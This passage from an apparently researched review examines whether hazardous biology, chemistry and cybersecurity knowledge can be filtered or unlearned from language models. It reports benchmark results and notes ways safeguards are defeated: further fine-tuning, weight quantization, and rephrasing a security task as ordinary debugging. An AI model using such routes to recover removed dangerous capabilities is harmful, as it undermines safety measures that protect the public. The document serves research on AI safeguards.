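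The domain's text therefore has no clear boundary with ordinary biomedical text. A developer can catch nearly all of it by also removing a large amount of ordinary biomedical text, or keep more of that text and risk missing some of the target. The 98% recall is also uncertain, because it depends partly on another model's judgments and because the papers in the test resemble those that supplied the terms. The list could miss a forum post that describes the same facts in everyday words.

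### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with two subsets of the WMDP biology questions, chosen to make guessing harder. The first contains the 868 multiple-choice questions that remained after they discarded 405 that three other models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options.

The second subset contains 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. For each question, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. Because the answers never appeared together, the model couldn't eliminate the less plausible ones by comparing them.

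| Filter | Multiple choice (%) | Without options (%) | General knowledge (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When the questions were asked without answer options, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance, and the weakly filtered model scored within two points of chance. Both still scored well above chance on multiple choice. Scores on general tests barely changed. The weakly filtered model's higher average on these tests comes almost entirely from one that involves predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

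Filtered models might have scored lower only because the filter had also removed quiz questions, which left the models less familiar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents from which they had removed hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

Another experiment suggests that some of the multiple-choice score reflects test-taking skill. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related papers with false information, then added the false papers to the second training phase. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although the researchers had expected it to make the models more ignorant. They suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions.

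The experiment has two main limits. The models were small and not trained as chatbots, and even the unfiltered model showed little knowledge, scoring only 11 points above chance when it had no options to compare. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 46.3% on the same questions.

### Relearning from 300 million tokens

To test how fast the knowledge would return, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 24,453 hazard-related papers, including those behind the WMDP questions. This training made two passes over the papers, totaling 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it better than any model with safeguards added after training. The researchers note that further training can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, so they describe the improvement as more than tenfold.

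This is strong evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Unlike the unlearned Harry Potter model, they had to learn the facts from the new text, and knowing ordinary biology evidently didn't let them do so quickly.

In a separate test, the new text was 80,000 of the removed documents that the classifier had rated most likely to be hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these raised scores less than the papers did, especially on questions without answer options. Many of the questions probably depend on details that appear in few documents outside the papers, which would make those details easier to filter out than widely repeated knowledge.

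Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since WMDP alone cost more than $200,000 to develop. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt.

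The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, but less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. On this view, hazardous biology is fairly localized in the training data. This does not establish where a model trained on all the data would store that knowledge.

### The case of gpt-oss-120b

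OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is a useful test of whether these results extend to larger models, where filtering out hazardous biology may not leave a model ignorant of it. Meta measured its score on WMDP biology at 86.3%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. That was level with Llama 4 Maverick and slightly above Qwen3-Coder, another large open model, which scored 83.2%.

It isn't clear how much hazardous biology gpt-oss-120b saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI among the developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, but say that none has given precise details of what or how much it removed, or how it checked the result. If OpenAI did not filter hazardous biology effectively, the high score doesn't count against filtering. If it did, there are at least three possible explanations for the score.

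One is that the filter missed some of the text, which can add up to a lot in a large training set. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set concerns hazardous biology and a filter catches 98% of it. The model would still be trained on 2 billion such tokens, more than six times as many as in the relearning test. On the same assumptions, the filter would miss only 110 million of the 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A filter that works for a small model may therefore leave enough for a larger one to learn from.

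The model may also have inferred answers from general biology. Meta ran it at its highest reasoning setting and let it write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* chose an answer without reasoning. Consistent with this explanation, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 27.3% for Llama 4 Maverick and 22.0% for human experts. The two models had nearly the same WMDP score, so the difference probably reflects something other than the facts WMDP tests, such as better reasoning, although their margins of error overlap slightly.

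Finally, some of the questions are easy to guess. The three models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55% on the full biology set. But guessing can't explain most of the result. Even if gpt-oss-120b answered all 405 of the easily guessed questions correctly, it must have answered about 80% of the other 868 correctly to reach 86.3%. On those 868, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% and the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 43%. A strong reasoning model might find clues in them that the three screening models missed, but probably not in enough of them to explain such a high score.

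Guessing well also takes some knowledge of biology, because a model that knows more about viruses is better at spotting implausible options. On the 405 easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 73.3%, and the strongly filtered one scored 49.1%.

The main remaining explanations are text that the filter missed and inference by the model. Researchers would need either the training data or a second version of gpt-oss-120b trained without filtering to tell them apart. The high score shows that a model's knowledge still needs to be tested even when its developer says it filtered the training data.

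### Biology on the four tests

No experiment has yet found a compact set of weights that holds hazardous biology. Selective synaptic dampening, one of the older methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, identifies weights that matter more for hazardous text than for ordinary text and shrinks them. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 50.2%, but general knowledge fell further, from 58.1% to 40.7%, and college biology fell from 68.1% to 46.5%. This suggests that the selected weights also supported much of the model's other knowledge. The evidence is limited because the method was designed for image classifiers and may have selected the weights poorly. Attempts to switch off biology features also had side effects. Researchers have since tried to confine such knowledge to a separable part of the model during training, using SGTM for Wikipedia biology and GRAM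 for virology.

The measured damage from removing hazardous biology depends on which neighboring subjects the researchers test, as the RMU scores show. Filtering appears less damaging, but *Deep Ignorance* doesn't report its effect on ordinary virology. Its separate biology score covers only high-school and college biology. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. An average over all 57 subjects would hardly reveal damage to these two, since a 20-point fall in both would lower it by only 0.7 points if every subject counted equally. A filter that removes eight harmless documents for each hazardous one could well weaken a model's knowledge of infectious disease.

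O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

The measured effect of filtering out specialist text depends on the question format. On multiple-choice questions, the strongly filtered model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, and the weakly filtered one kept 50%. Without answer options, the shares were zero and 16%, respectively. The results without options are probably more relevant to misuse, because someone planning an attack has no set of options guaranteed to include the right answer. By that measure, a small model infers very little of this knowledge from ordinary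 biology. A larger model that reasons before answering could infer more. Filtering is least likely to remove laboratory skills, because a model can learn them from harmless research.

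## Chemistry

Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for the WMDP benchmark, but they tried to remove only biology and cybersecurity knowledge from models. Later researchers applied unlearning to hazardous chemistry, but they have run far fewer experiments on it than on biology. The common view that chemistry is especially diffuse is therefore based mostly on an argument about the nature of chemical knowledge.

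### Two reasons for leaving chemistry alone

Li and colleagues write only that they were "more uncertain" whether the safety benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities. According to TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems*, the researchers judged that dangerous knowledge is much more tightly intertwined with general knowledge in chemistry than in biology or cybersecurity, and that chemical knowledge could enable less damage.

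Only the claim about intertwined knowledge concerns how a model stores chemistry. The claim about damage could be true even if all hazardous chemistry were stored in a few separable weights. Either could justify the decision not to unlearn chemistry, since entanglement means unlearning would remove more useful knowledge, and a smaller potential harm means it would bring less benefit. The paper doesn't explain either reason in detail or report a measurement of entanglement within chemistry, so the decision is weak evidence that chemistry is diffuse. Dual use alone can't explain the decision, because Li and colleagues also write that most cybersecurity knowledge can serve both attack and defense, and they still unlearned cybersecurity.

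### The argument that chemistry is diffuse

According to this argument, a model made to forget a list of dangerous compounds could still derive them, because general rules of reactivity generate many specific answers and chemists use the same operations to make harmless and harmful products.

Ordinary chemistry has many such rules. An acid and an alcohol can combine to form an ester, so a model that knows this rule and the names of 20 acids and 20 alcohols can name 400 esters, including many it has never read about. Regular trends also let a model estimate numbers. Pentanol boils at about 138 °C and heptanol at about 176 °C. A model that had never seen the boiling point of hexanol, which comes between them, could guess the midpoint of 157 °C and be almost exactly right.

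But much of chemistry can't be predicted from the rules. For example, the ester rule can't be used to work out which of the 400 products smells of bananas, because that depends on receptors in the nose. Chemists often have to measure how a compound affects the body, or which conditions give a good yield. Many of WMDP's chemistry questions also have little to do with reactions. In the early version, 121 of the 412 questions covered sourcing, deployment and avoiding detection, about as many as covered synthesis, purification and analysis (119).

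The closest evidence on inference comes from biology and cybersecurity. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether WMDP's correct answers shared any content word of at least seven characters with the texts that researchers use to unlearn each domain. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many matches were coincidental. A substantial share of the questions therefore depends on knowledge from outside those texts. However, a model could have read the answers elsewhere, so this doesn't show that it inferred them.

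The premise about shared operations is easier to accept, because purifying and identifying a product takes much the same skills whether it is a medicine or a poison. Ordinary handbooks list chemical properties that matter to an attacker, such as solubility and density. A model that lost all of this knowledge would be of little use to a chemistry student. Still, some practical knowledge may be more specialized. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker would usually have to work outside a regulated, well-stocked laboratory, which makes careful temperature control harder. Most chemists have less need to know how to work around such problems.

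Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow for every detail. If no rule predicts a detail and only a few documents contain it, a developer could in principle filter it out, just as removing the Harry Potter books would remove the name of his owl. The small filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues inferred very little hazardous biology from ordinary biology. A model may also be able to work out the properties of a named compound without knowing which of thousands of compounds matter. WMDP is poorly suited to testing this because two additional experts checked each chemistry question for sensitive information, which probably removed many of the rare details that would be easiest to separate.

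### Chemistry scores after other subjects are removed

Experiments that unlearn biology and cybersecurity often report chemistry scores too. These show whether removing the other domains damages chemistry.

RMU lowered chemistry scores only slightly. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports drops from 48.3% to 47.1% in Zephyr-7B, from 56.9% to 54.7% in Yi-34B, and from 53.4% to 52.7% in Mixtral-8x7B. The earlier method, CUT, had a somewhat larger effect in experiments by Li and colleagues, lowering Zephyr-7B from 44.2% to 40.5% and Yi-34B from 54.4% to 50.2%.

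Such small changes are hard to interpret because the released test has only 408 chemistry questions. For a model that answers a share *p* of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 408).

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error for the chemistry questions is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 1,273 biology questions. Reflection AI reported a chemistry score of 62.4% for Beam, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 67%. Comparing one model before and after unlearning is usually more precise because the questions are the same, but Zephyr-7B's fall of 1.2 points after RMU is only about five questions. All five scores fell, which suggests a small real effect.

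The test's small size also makes it hard to check the argument from chemical rules. If a model answered half of the 20 purification questions correctly, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Comparing questions answerable from rules with questions about arbitrary details would require a larger test.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested Zephyr-7B with another measure, the length of an answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt found to produce it. A lower ratio means the answer is harder to extract. After RMU, the median ratio fell from 2.50 to 1.25 in biology but stayed at 1.67 in chemistry. Negative preference optimization was less selective, as using it to remove biology also lowered the median ratio for chemistry to 1.57.

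RMU disrupts activations on text that resembles its forget set, so it may be selective simply because a chemistry question doesn't look much like a virology paper. Chemistry and virology could still share many weights. These results also leave open whether hazardous chemistry can be separated from ordinary chemistry.

### Unlearning hazardous chemistry directly

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous chemistry knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a private collection of texts as the forget set. They then trained each altered model further in 24 ways, for 500 steps each. Most of these runs used the hazardous chemistry texts.

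The table shows the results. "Unrelated subjects" is the MMLU score without the subjects related to chemistry.

| Method | Hazardous chemistry (%) | Hazardous chemistry after further training (%) | Unrelated subjects before further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| Max Entropy | 50.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 |
| Min Posterior | 49.5 | 47.5 | 66.8 |
| LLMU | 30.1 | 44.3 | 67.0 |
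| RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |

RMU removed 89% of the model's margin above chance in chemistry and lowered the score on unrelated subjects by only 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points for biology. The smaller drop is still compatible with the view that chemistry is more entangled, because that view predicts damage mainly to general chemistry, and Tamirisa and colleagues left the related subjects out of their measure of general knowledge. A model could have lost much of its school chemistry without any effect on the figures in the table.

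The method also mattered. Max Entropy trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all next tokens when it reads hazardous text. It lowered the biology score from 70.5% to 33.2% but had no clear effect on the chemistry score. Hazardous chemistry may be harder to remove this way, or the private texts may have covered the test questions less well.

TAR, the paper's own method, aims to stop a model from relearning hazardous knowledge. It first scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. It then repeatedly simulates up to 64 steps of further training and adjusts the original weights so that the model's predictions on hazardous text would stay close to random after such training. A second objective protects performance on other text.

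Under TAR, the chemistry score stayed near chance after further training, but the method lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 11.7 points. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where TAR kept hazardous scores low after further training, general scores were low too. The model may therefore have been failing broadly rather than lacking only chemistry knowledge. It could still learn some harmless material, since further training on economics raised its economics score from 58.6% to 62.8% while its hazardous chemistry score stayed near chance.

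The embedding-corruption paper reduced five models' WMDP chemistry scores to chance level, between 23.4% and 27.0%, without changing the models' weights. Its method, ECO, uses a separate classifier to recognize prompts about hazardous subjects and corrupts the numbers that represent their words before the model processes them. MMLU scores didn't change, but they would probably have fallen by a few tenths of a point if the classifier had flagged all the school and college chemistry questions, which make up about 2% of that test. The unchanged scores suggest that a classifier can distinguish WMDP's chemistry questions from ordinary ones fairly well, even if the model answers both with the same knowledge.

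### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic could keep such knowledge out of a model from the start. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, then trained new models on the rest.

Their filter was a small language model fine-tuned to score each document for harmfulness. To test it, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless documents that answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and had a version of Claude without refusal training write harmful ones that answered WMDP questions. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 out of 1.

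Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a slightly better classifier (F1 of 0.96) but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. When the researchers added it as a second step after the small classifier, the filtered model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. The high F1 scores are therefore weak evidence that hazardous chemistry has a clear boundary in real text.

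Filtering the training data with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which erased a third of the model's margin above chance. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, mathematics, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples, so a smaller training set can't explain the difference.

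Chen and colleagues report only one combined score for hazardous knowledge, so we can't tell how much of this effect was in chemistry. If the score gives equal weight to all the released biology and chemistry questions, chemistry accounts for only about a quarter of it, and a fall of 3.8 points in biology alone would produce the whole result. The researchers also combined ordinary chemistry and ordinary biology into one score. They found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed this score, so some of the text that supports ordinary science evidently resembles the hazardous text.

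### Chemistry on the four tests

There is no direct evidence on where models store hazardous chemistry, since the experiments above did not trace it to particular weights or features. Selective synaptic dampening provides indirect evidence. When researchers used it to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the chemistry score fell from 48.3% to 33.8%, a loss of 62% of its margin above chance. Biology, one of the targets, lost only 36% of its margin. The weights that the method shrank evidently supported chemistry and much of the model's other knowledge as well.

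The direct evidence on damage to other abilities covers only subjects unrelated to chemistry. Unlearning could damage general chemistry much more. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove other academic subjects from Zephyr-7B, the effect on related subjects varied widely. Removing international and professional law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%, while removing physics lowered the mathematics score only from 34.6% to 33.5%. The damage to general chemistry might resemble either case, depending on how much general chemistry overlaps with the hazardous part.

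Tamirisa and colleagues tested relearning directly and found that further training after RMU restored an average of 91% of the lost chemistry score. But they had no control model that had never seen the hazardous texts, so their results don't show whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights or the model quickly relearned it with the help of general chemistry.

There is also no direct evidence of how much hazardous chemistry a model would know without the specialist text. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the margin above chance survived filtering, but that figure combines domains. It also includes answers that the model could have learned from documents the filter missed or guessed from clues in the options. To measure how much a model infers from chemical rules, researchers would need to filter out hazardous chemistry alone, keep ordinary chemistry, and ask questions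 without answer options.

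## Cybersecurity

The argument that chemistry is diffuse depends on general rules that generate specific answers. Cybersecurity has such rules too, because finding a weakness in a program requires working out what the program does, a skill that programmers also use to fix code and that models learn from ordinary code. The domain also includes many facts, such as the names of known flaws, which a model could store differently.

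### Facts and skill

Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014, involves both localized and diffuse knowledge. It affected OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Its identifier, CVE-2014-0160, is an arbitrary label that a model could not work out without having read it. The flaw was that OpenSSL did not check the length stated in an incoming message against the message's real length, so it could send back private data from memory. Someone who reads code carefully could notice the missing check without having heard of Heartbleed.

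A vulnerability's identifier appears in a limited number of texts, and predicting other text hardly depends on it, so a model might store it about as compactly as it stores which sport an athlete plays. Predicting the next line of a program, however, often requires tracking what each variable contains and how much space it occupies. The weights that do this reduce error on huge amounts of harmless code, and the model probably uses many of them to spot a missing check. A long attack also requires planning and recovering from mistakes, as any long task does. This reasoning suggests that skill is more diffuse than facts, but it isn't a measurement.

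Facts about common tools and protocols probably fall between localized and diffuse. Network administrators need many of the same facts as attackers, so manuals, courses and forum answers repeat them. Removing a few specialist sources would leave these facts in the training data.

WMDP's cybersecurity questions test both factual knowledge and skill, and 881 of the 1,987 (44%) involve interpreting code or network packets. They follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. Li and colleagues devoted about 63% of the released questions to finding flaws and developing exploits for them, because this stage is often the hardest and can take years. Much less skilled attackers can use an exploit once someone has packaged it in a tool.

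### What RMU removed

Li and colleagues used RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, to remove cybersecurity and biology knowledge together. They collected the hazardous cybersecurity text by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms related to attacks. They kept only passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive content.

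The table shows percent accuracy before and after RMU. The last two columns cover MMLU subjects with 100 questions each, so their margins of error are up to 10 points.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 |

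RMU clearly lowered the models' scores in ordinary computer security, while the changes in college computer science could be random variation. The loss in computer security was between 40% and 64% of the models' margin above random guessing, which was smaller than the loss of 63% or more in introductory virology. Hazardous knowledge may be easier to separate from introductory material in cybersecurity than in virology, or the GitHub passages may have resembled the exam questions less than the virology papers did.

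Zephyr-7B's score fell by 15.8 points in cybersecurity and by 32.5 points in biology, which makes the removal of biology look twice as thorough. But the model also had less cybersecurity knowledge to lose. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score *s* is then

s = k + 0.25(1 − k), so k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

On this assumption, Zephyr-7B had the knowledge to answer 25% of the cybersecurity questions and 52% of the biology questions before RMU. RMU reduced these shares to 4% and 8%, removing about five sixths of the knowledge in each domain.

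The low starting score also makes it unclear what kind of knowledge RMU removed. Zephyr-7B may have had hardly any code-reading skill to lose, since it could have scored 44.0% overall by guessing on all 881 questions about interpreting code and packets and answering 59% of the other questions correctly.

### Newer comparisons with biology

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, applied eight unlearning methods to StableLM Zephyr 3B and tested the model in cybersecurity and biology. Before unlearning, the model scored only 35.8% in cybersecurity, compared with 53.0% in biology. Kim and colleagues also reported results in both domains for TULIP, the method that picks a layer for each token.

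The next table converts these results and those for RMU into the share of each model's margin above chance that unlearning removed.

| Model | Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 83% | 84% |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 84% | 89% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 79% | 82% |
| Zephyr-7B | TULIP | 90% | 70% |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | Average of eight methods | 53% | 52% |

Cybersecurity and biology do not differ consistently in how much knowledge is removed. RMU removed slightly more of the biology knowledge, and TULIP removed much more of the cybersecurity knowledge while doing less damage to general knowledge. Of the eight methods Koh and colleagues tested, five removed a larger share of the cybersecurity knowledge and three removed a larger share of the biology knowledge.

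The results for the eight methods provide little evidence about whether either domain is separable. To compare the methods fairly, Koh and colleagues selected versions of the model that scored about 35% on general knowledge, down from 45%. These versions had lost roughly half of their margin above chance on general knowledge, about the same share as in the two hazardous domains. Cybersecurity scores are also imprecise for such a weak model, because the margin of error is about 2 points and the model started only 10.8 points above chance.

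*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a more selective result, using a method that changes a model's activations without changing its weights. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its general knowledge score fell by less than one point. Hazardous cybersecurity questions evidently produce activations that can be distinguished from those for most other questions. Because the weights stayed the same, the result doesn't show that the model stores the answers separately from other knowledge.

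### Skill that grows with general ability

Recent models are far better at attacking software than the models in these unlearning experiments, and at least some of the improvement came without targeted training. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any such skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability". It adds in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it also avoided such training for the previous model, Opus 4.8, so comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much cyber skill can grow without it.

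The table also includes Claude Mythos 5, a model with stronger cyber skills. Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards switched off. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner doesn't want.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Complete exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 22 | 131 | 221 |
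| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Multi-stage attack simulations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every measure, and on two by a very large factor. Anthropic also describes large gains in general coding and long computer tasks, which would explain the improvement if hacking relies on the same skills. Meta's tests of four open models fit this explanation, since the model with the highest score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which test factual knowledge, solved the fewest hacking exercises.

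Still, avoiding cyber tasks in training does not filter cybersecurity out of the training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on public internet text, which contains a lot about security. The data runs to May 2026, so it may describe some of the flaws in the browser tests, and part of the improvement could come from newer facts. The attack simulations are a better test of skill because their designers built them from scratch and kept them private. Opus 5's gain there was smaller, at 9.3 percentage points, but this test used only nine scenarios and required the model to sustain an attack over many stages.

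Anthropic's explanation is therefore plausible, but it is an inference from the scores. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ in many ways, and Anthropic did not train two models that differed only in the amount of ordinary code in their training data.

### An attempt to reduce the skill selectively

While training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to weaken the model's cyber ability without weakening its other abilities. ITPro reported that the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities."

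*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the commentator thezvi, summarizes the published results as showing that Opus 4.7 is similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in cyber ability but more capable overall. The effort to reduce cyber ability could have offset the gains that general improvement would otherwise have brought, but cyber ability might also have stayed level for some other reason. Measuring how much the effort reduced cyber ability, and what else the model lost, would require a second version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

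Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but their cyber skill did not stay constant from one model to the next. For Opus 5, Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that detect and block some requests. The classifiers let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, because this is part of writing secure software, but block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to request. Removing the skill itself would hinder developers as well as attackers, because both need to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it.

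### The case for specialist knowledge

Some of an attacker's knowledge may still be specialized enough to withhold from a model. Details of a particular flaw lose much of their value once most users have installed the fix, and a model can't have read about a flaw that became public after its training. If complicated attacks depend on such details, a developer could limit a model's ability to carry them out by filtering the details from its training data, even if the model remained an excellent programmer.

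The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gives this argument some support. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and found flaws in almost as many open-source targets, but it was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts and completed an exploit in 60% of those, compared with 225 attempts and 98% for Mythos 5. Exploitation therefore seems to require something that general coding tests don't measure well, which could be specialist knowledge, targeted practice, or an ability to persist with difficult technical problems.

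The advantage soon narrowed or disappeared. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months after the one for Opus 5, reported that the new Opus model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test included. These scores alone can't show whether general improvement or targeted training closed the gap.

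Models also do better when the test gives them clues about particular flaws. In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model a set of known crashes to start from, and Opus 5 produced a complete exploit in 52% of attempts. In the open-source test, it had no such clues and produced complete exploits for only 4 of about 830 targets. The targets differed in difficulty, so the lack of clues can't explain the whole difference.

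The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on longer attacks. In 8 of 10 attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, although the simulations were small and nobody was actively defending them. Such simulations contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused login details, which are all common in real networks. A developer could hardly withhold knowledge of these weaknesses without making the model useless to the people who fix them.

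An older model, Mythos Preview, completed a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, but neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 completed it. Attacks on unusual equipment may depend more on specialist knowledge, though the institute drew no strong conclusion from Opus 5's limited progress.

Filtering also can't keep details from a model that can look them up. An agent with internet access can read a newly published description of a flaw, and the better it understands code, the more it can do with the description. Withholding details would therefore probably slow some attacks, especially on unusual systems, without removing the skill that makes the details useful.

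### Whether a question set can show that a skill is gone

Some WMDP questions test a small skill, such as working out what a short function does. None requires a model to find a flaw in a large program, test an idea, and try another when the first one fails.

Some of the questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human reviewers examined 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file. The paper's model, Gemma 2 9B, initially scored 58% on the full set. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 other questions and left its accuracy on the harmless ones at 58%, its score would be

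(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

If the model had known all 20 harmless answers, the ideal score would be 37%. A fall to 25%, which researchers often treat as complete success, would therefore suggest that the model had lost harmless knowledge too.

The more serious problem is that a method can lower the score by making the model fail whenever a question looks like a security question. The activation-redirecting method reached 26.5% without changing any weights. A model altered this way might fail to identify a missing length check in a WMDP question but find the same mistake when a programmer asks why a program crashes. The model would still have the skill, and an attacker could use it by describing the task differently.

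Low scores on WMDP can therefore show that a model no longer answers this kind of question, but not that it has lost the skill. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which tests unlearning in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions, also cautions that open-ended formats need further validation. A better experiment would give the original and altered models the same programs to examine, sometimes as a security task and sometimes as ordinary debugging. If the method had removed the skill, the altered model should also be worse at finding ordinary bugs, whereas a drop only on the security tasks would mean that the method had suppressed a topic.

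### Facts and skill on the four tests

The evidence on where models store cybersecurity facts is mostly indirect. An arbitrary identifier resembles the single facts that researchers have traced to early MLP layers, but the unlearning results above don't identify which weights hold such facts. If RMU mainly removed facts from the weak models it was tested on, the damage from removing them appears moderate. General knowledge barely changed, but knowledge of introductory computer security suffered badly.

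Facts removed by unlearning may return easily. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses a model's weights to 4-bit precision, and Shone and Dunlap's analysis of neurons suggested that most methods had only hidden the cybersecurity material. A model that never read an arbitrary identifier has almost no chance of producing it, but a developer may struggle to find all the texts that contain a domain's facts. *SHRED* found a matching word in the unlearning texts for fewer than half of WMDP's cybersecurity answers.

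Cybersecurity skill seems much more entangled with ordinary programming. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks weights, removed 47% of Zephyr-7B's margin above chance on WMDP cybersecurity but 60% of its margin in college computer science. This is weak evidence, because the method also targeted biology and damaged the model broadly. Researchers have used GRAM to train a separate cybersecurity module, but this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

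The damage to a model's programming ability from removing its hacking skill is largely unmeasured, because MMLU hardly tests writing or debugging programs. If the two abilities share as many weights as expected from how models are trained, the damage would be large. Further training on ordinary code might also restore the hacking skill without any hazardous text, because it would exercise much of that skill again.

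Opus 5 comes closest to showing how much cybersecurity skill a model can have without specialist training. It found flaws in twice as many open-source targets as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic avoided training either model on cyber tasks. Both models had still learned from security writing, so the comparison can't show how well a model would do if it had learned only from ordinary code.

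## Compartments built during training

Nothing in ordinary training pushes a model to store hacking skill separately from programming, or virology separately from medicine. A developer can create that separation by controlling which weights each training text can change. If virology papers can change only a small set of weights, whatever the model learns from them is stored in that set, which the developer can delete after training. Experiments of this kind test whether training can gather the knowledge in one place, and what the model loses as a result. They don't show where an ordinary model stores its knowledge of virology.

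### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general method. Training adjusts a model's weights according to gradients, which measure how a change in each part of the network would have affected the error. Gradient routing leaves the prediction alone but multiplies the gradients by numbers that the developer chooses for each piece of training data:

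routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × (effect of v on u).

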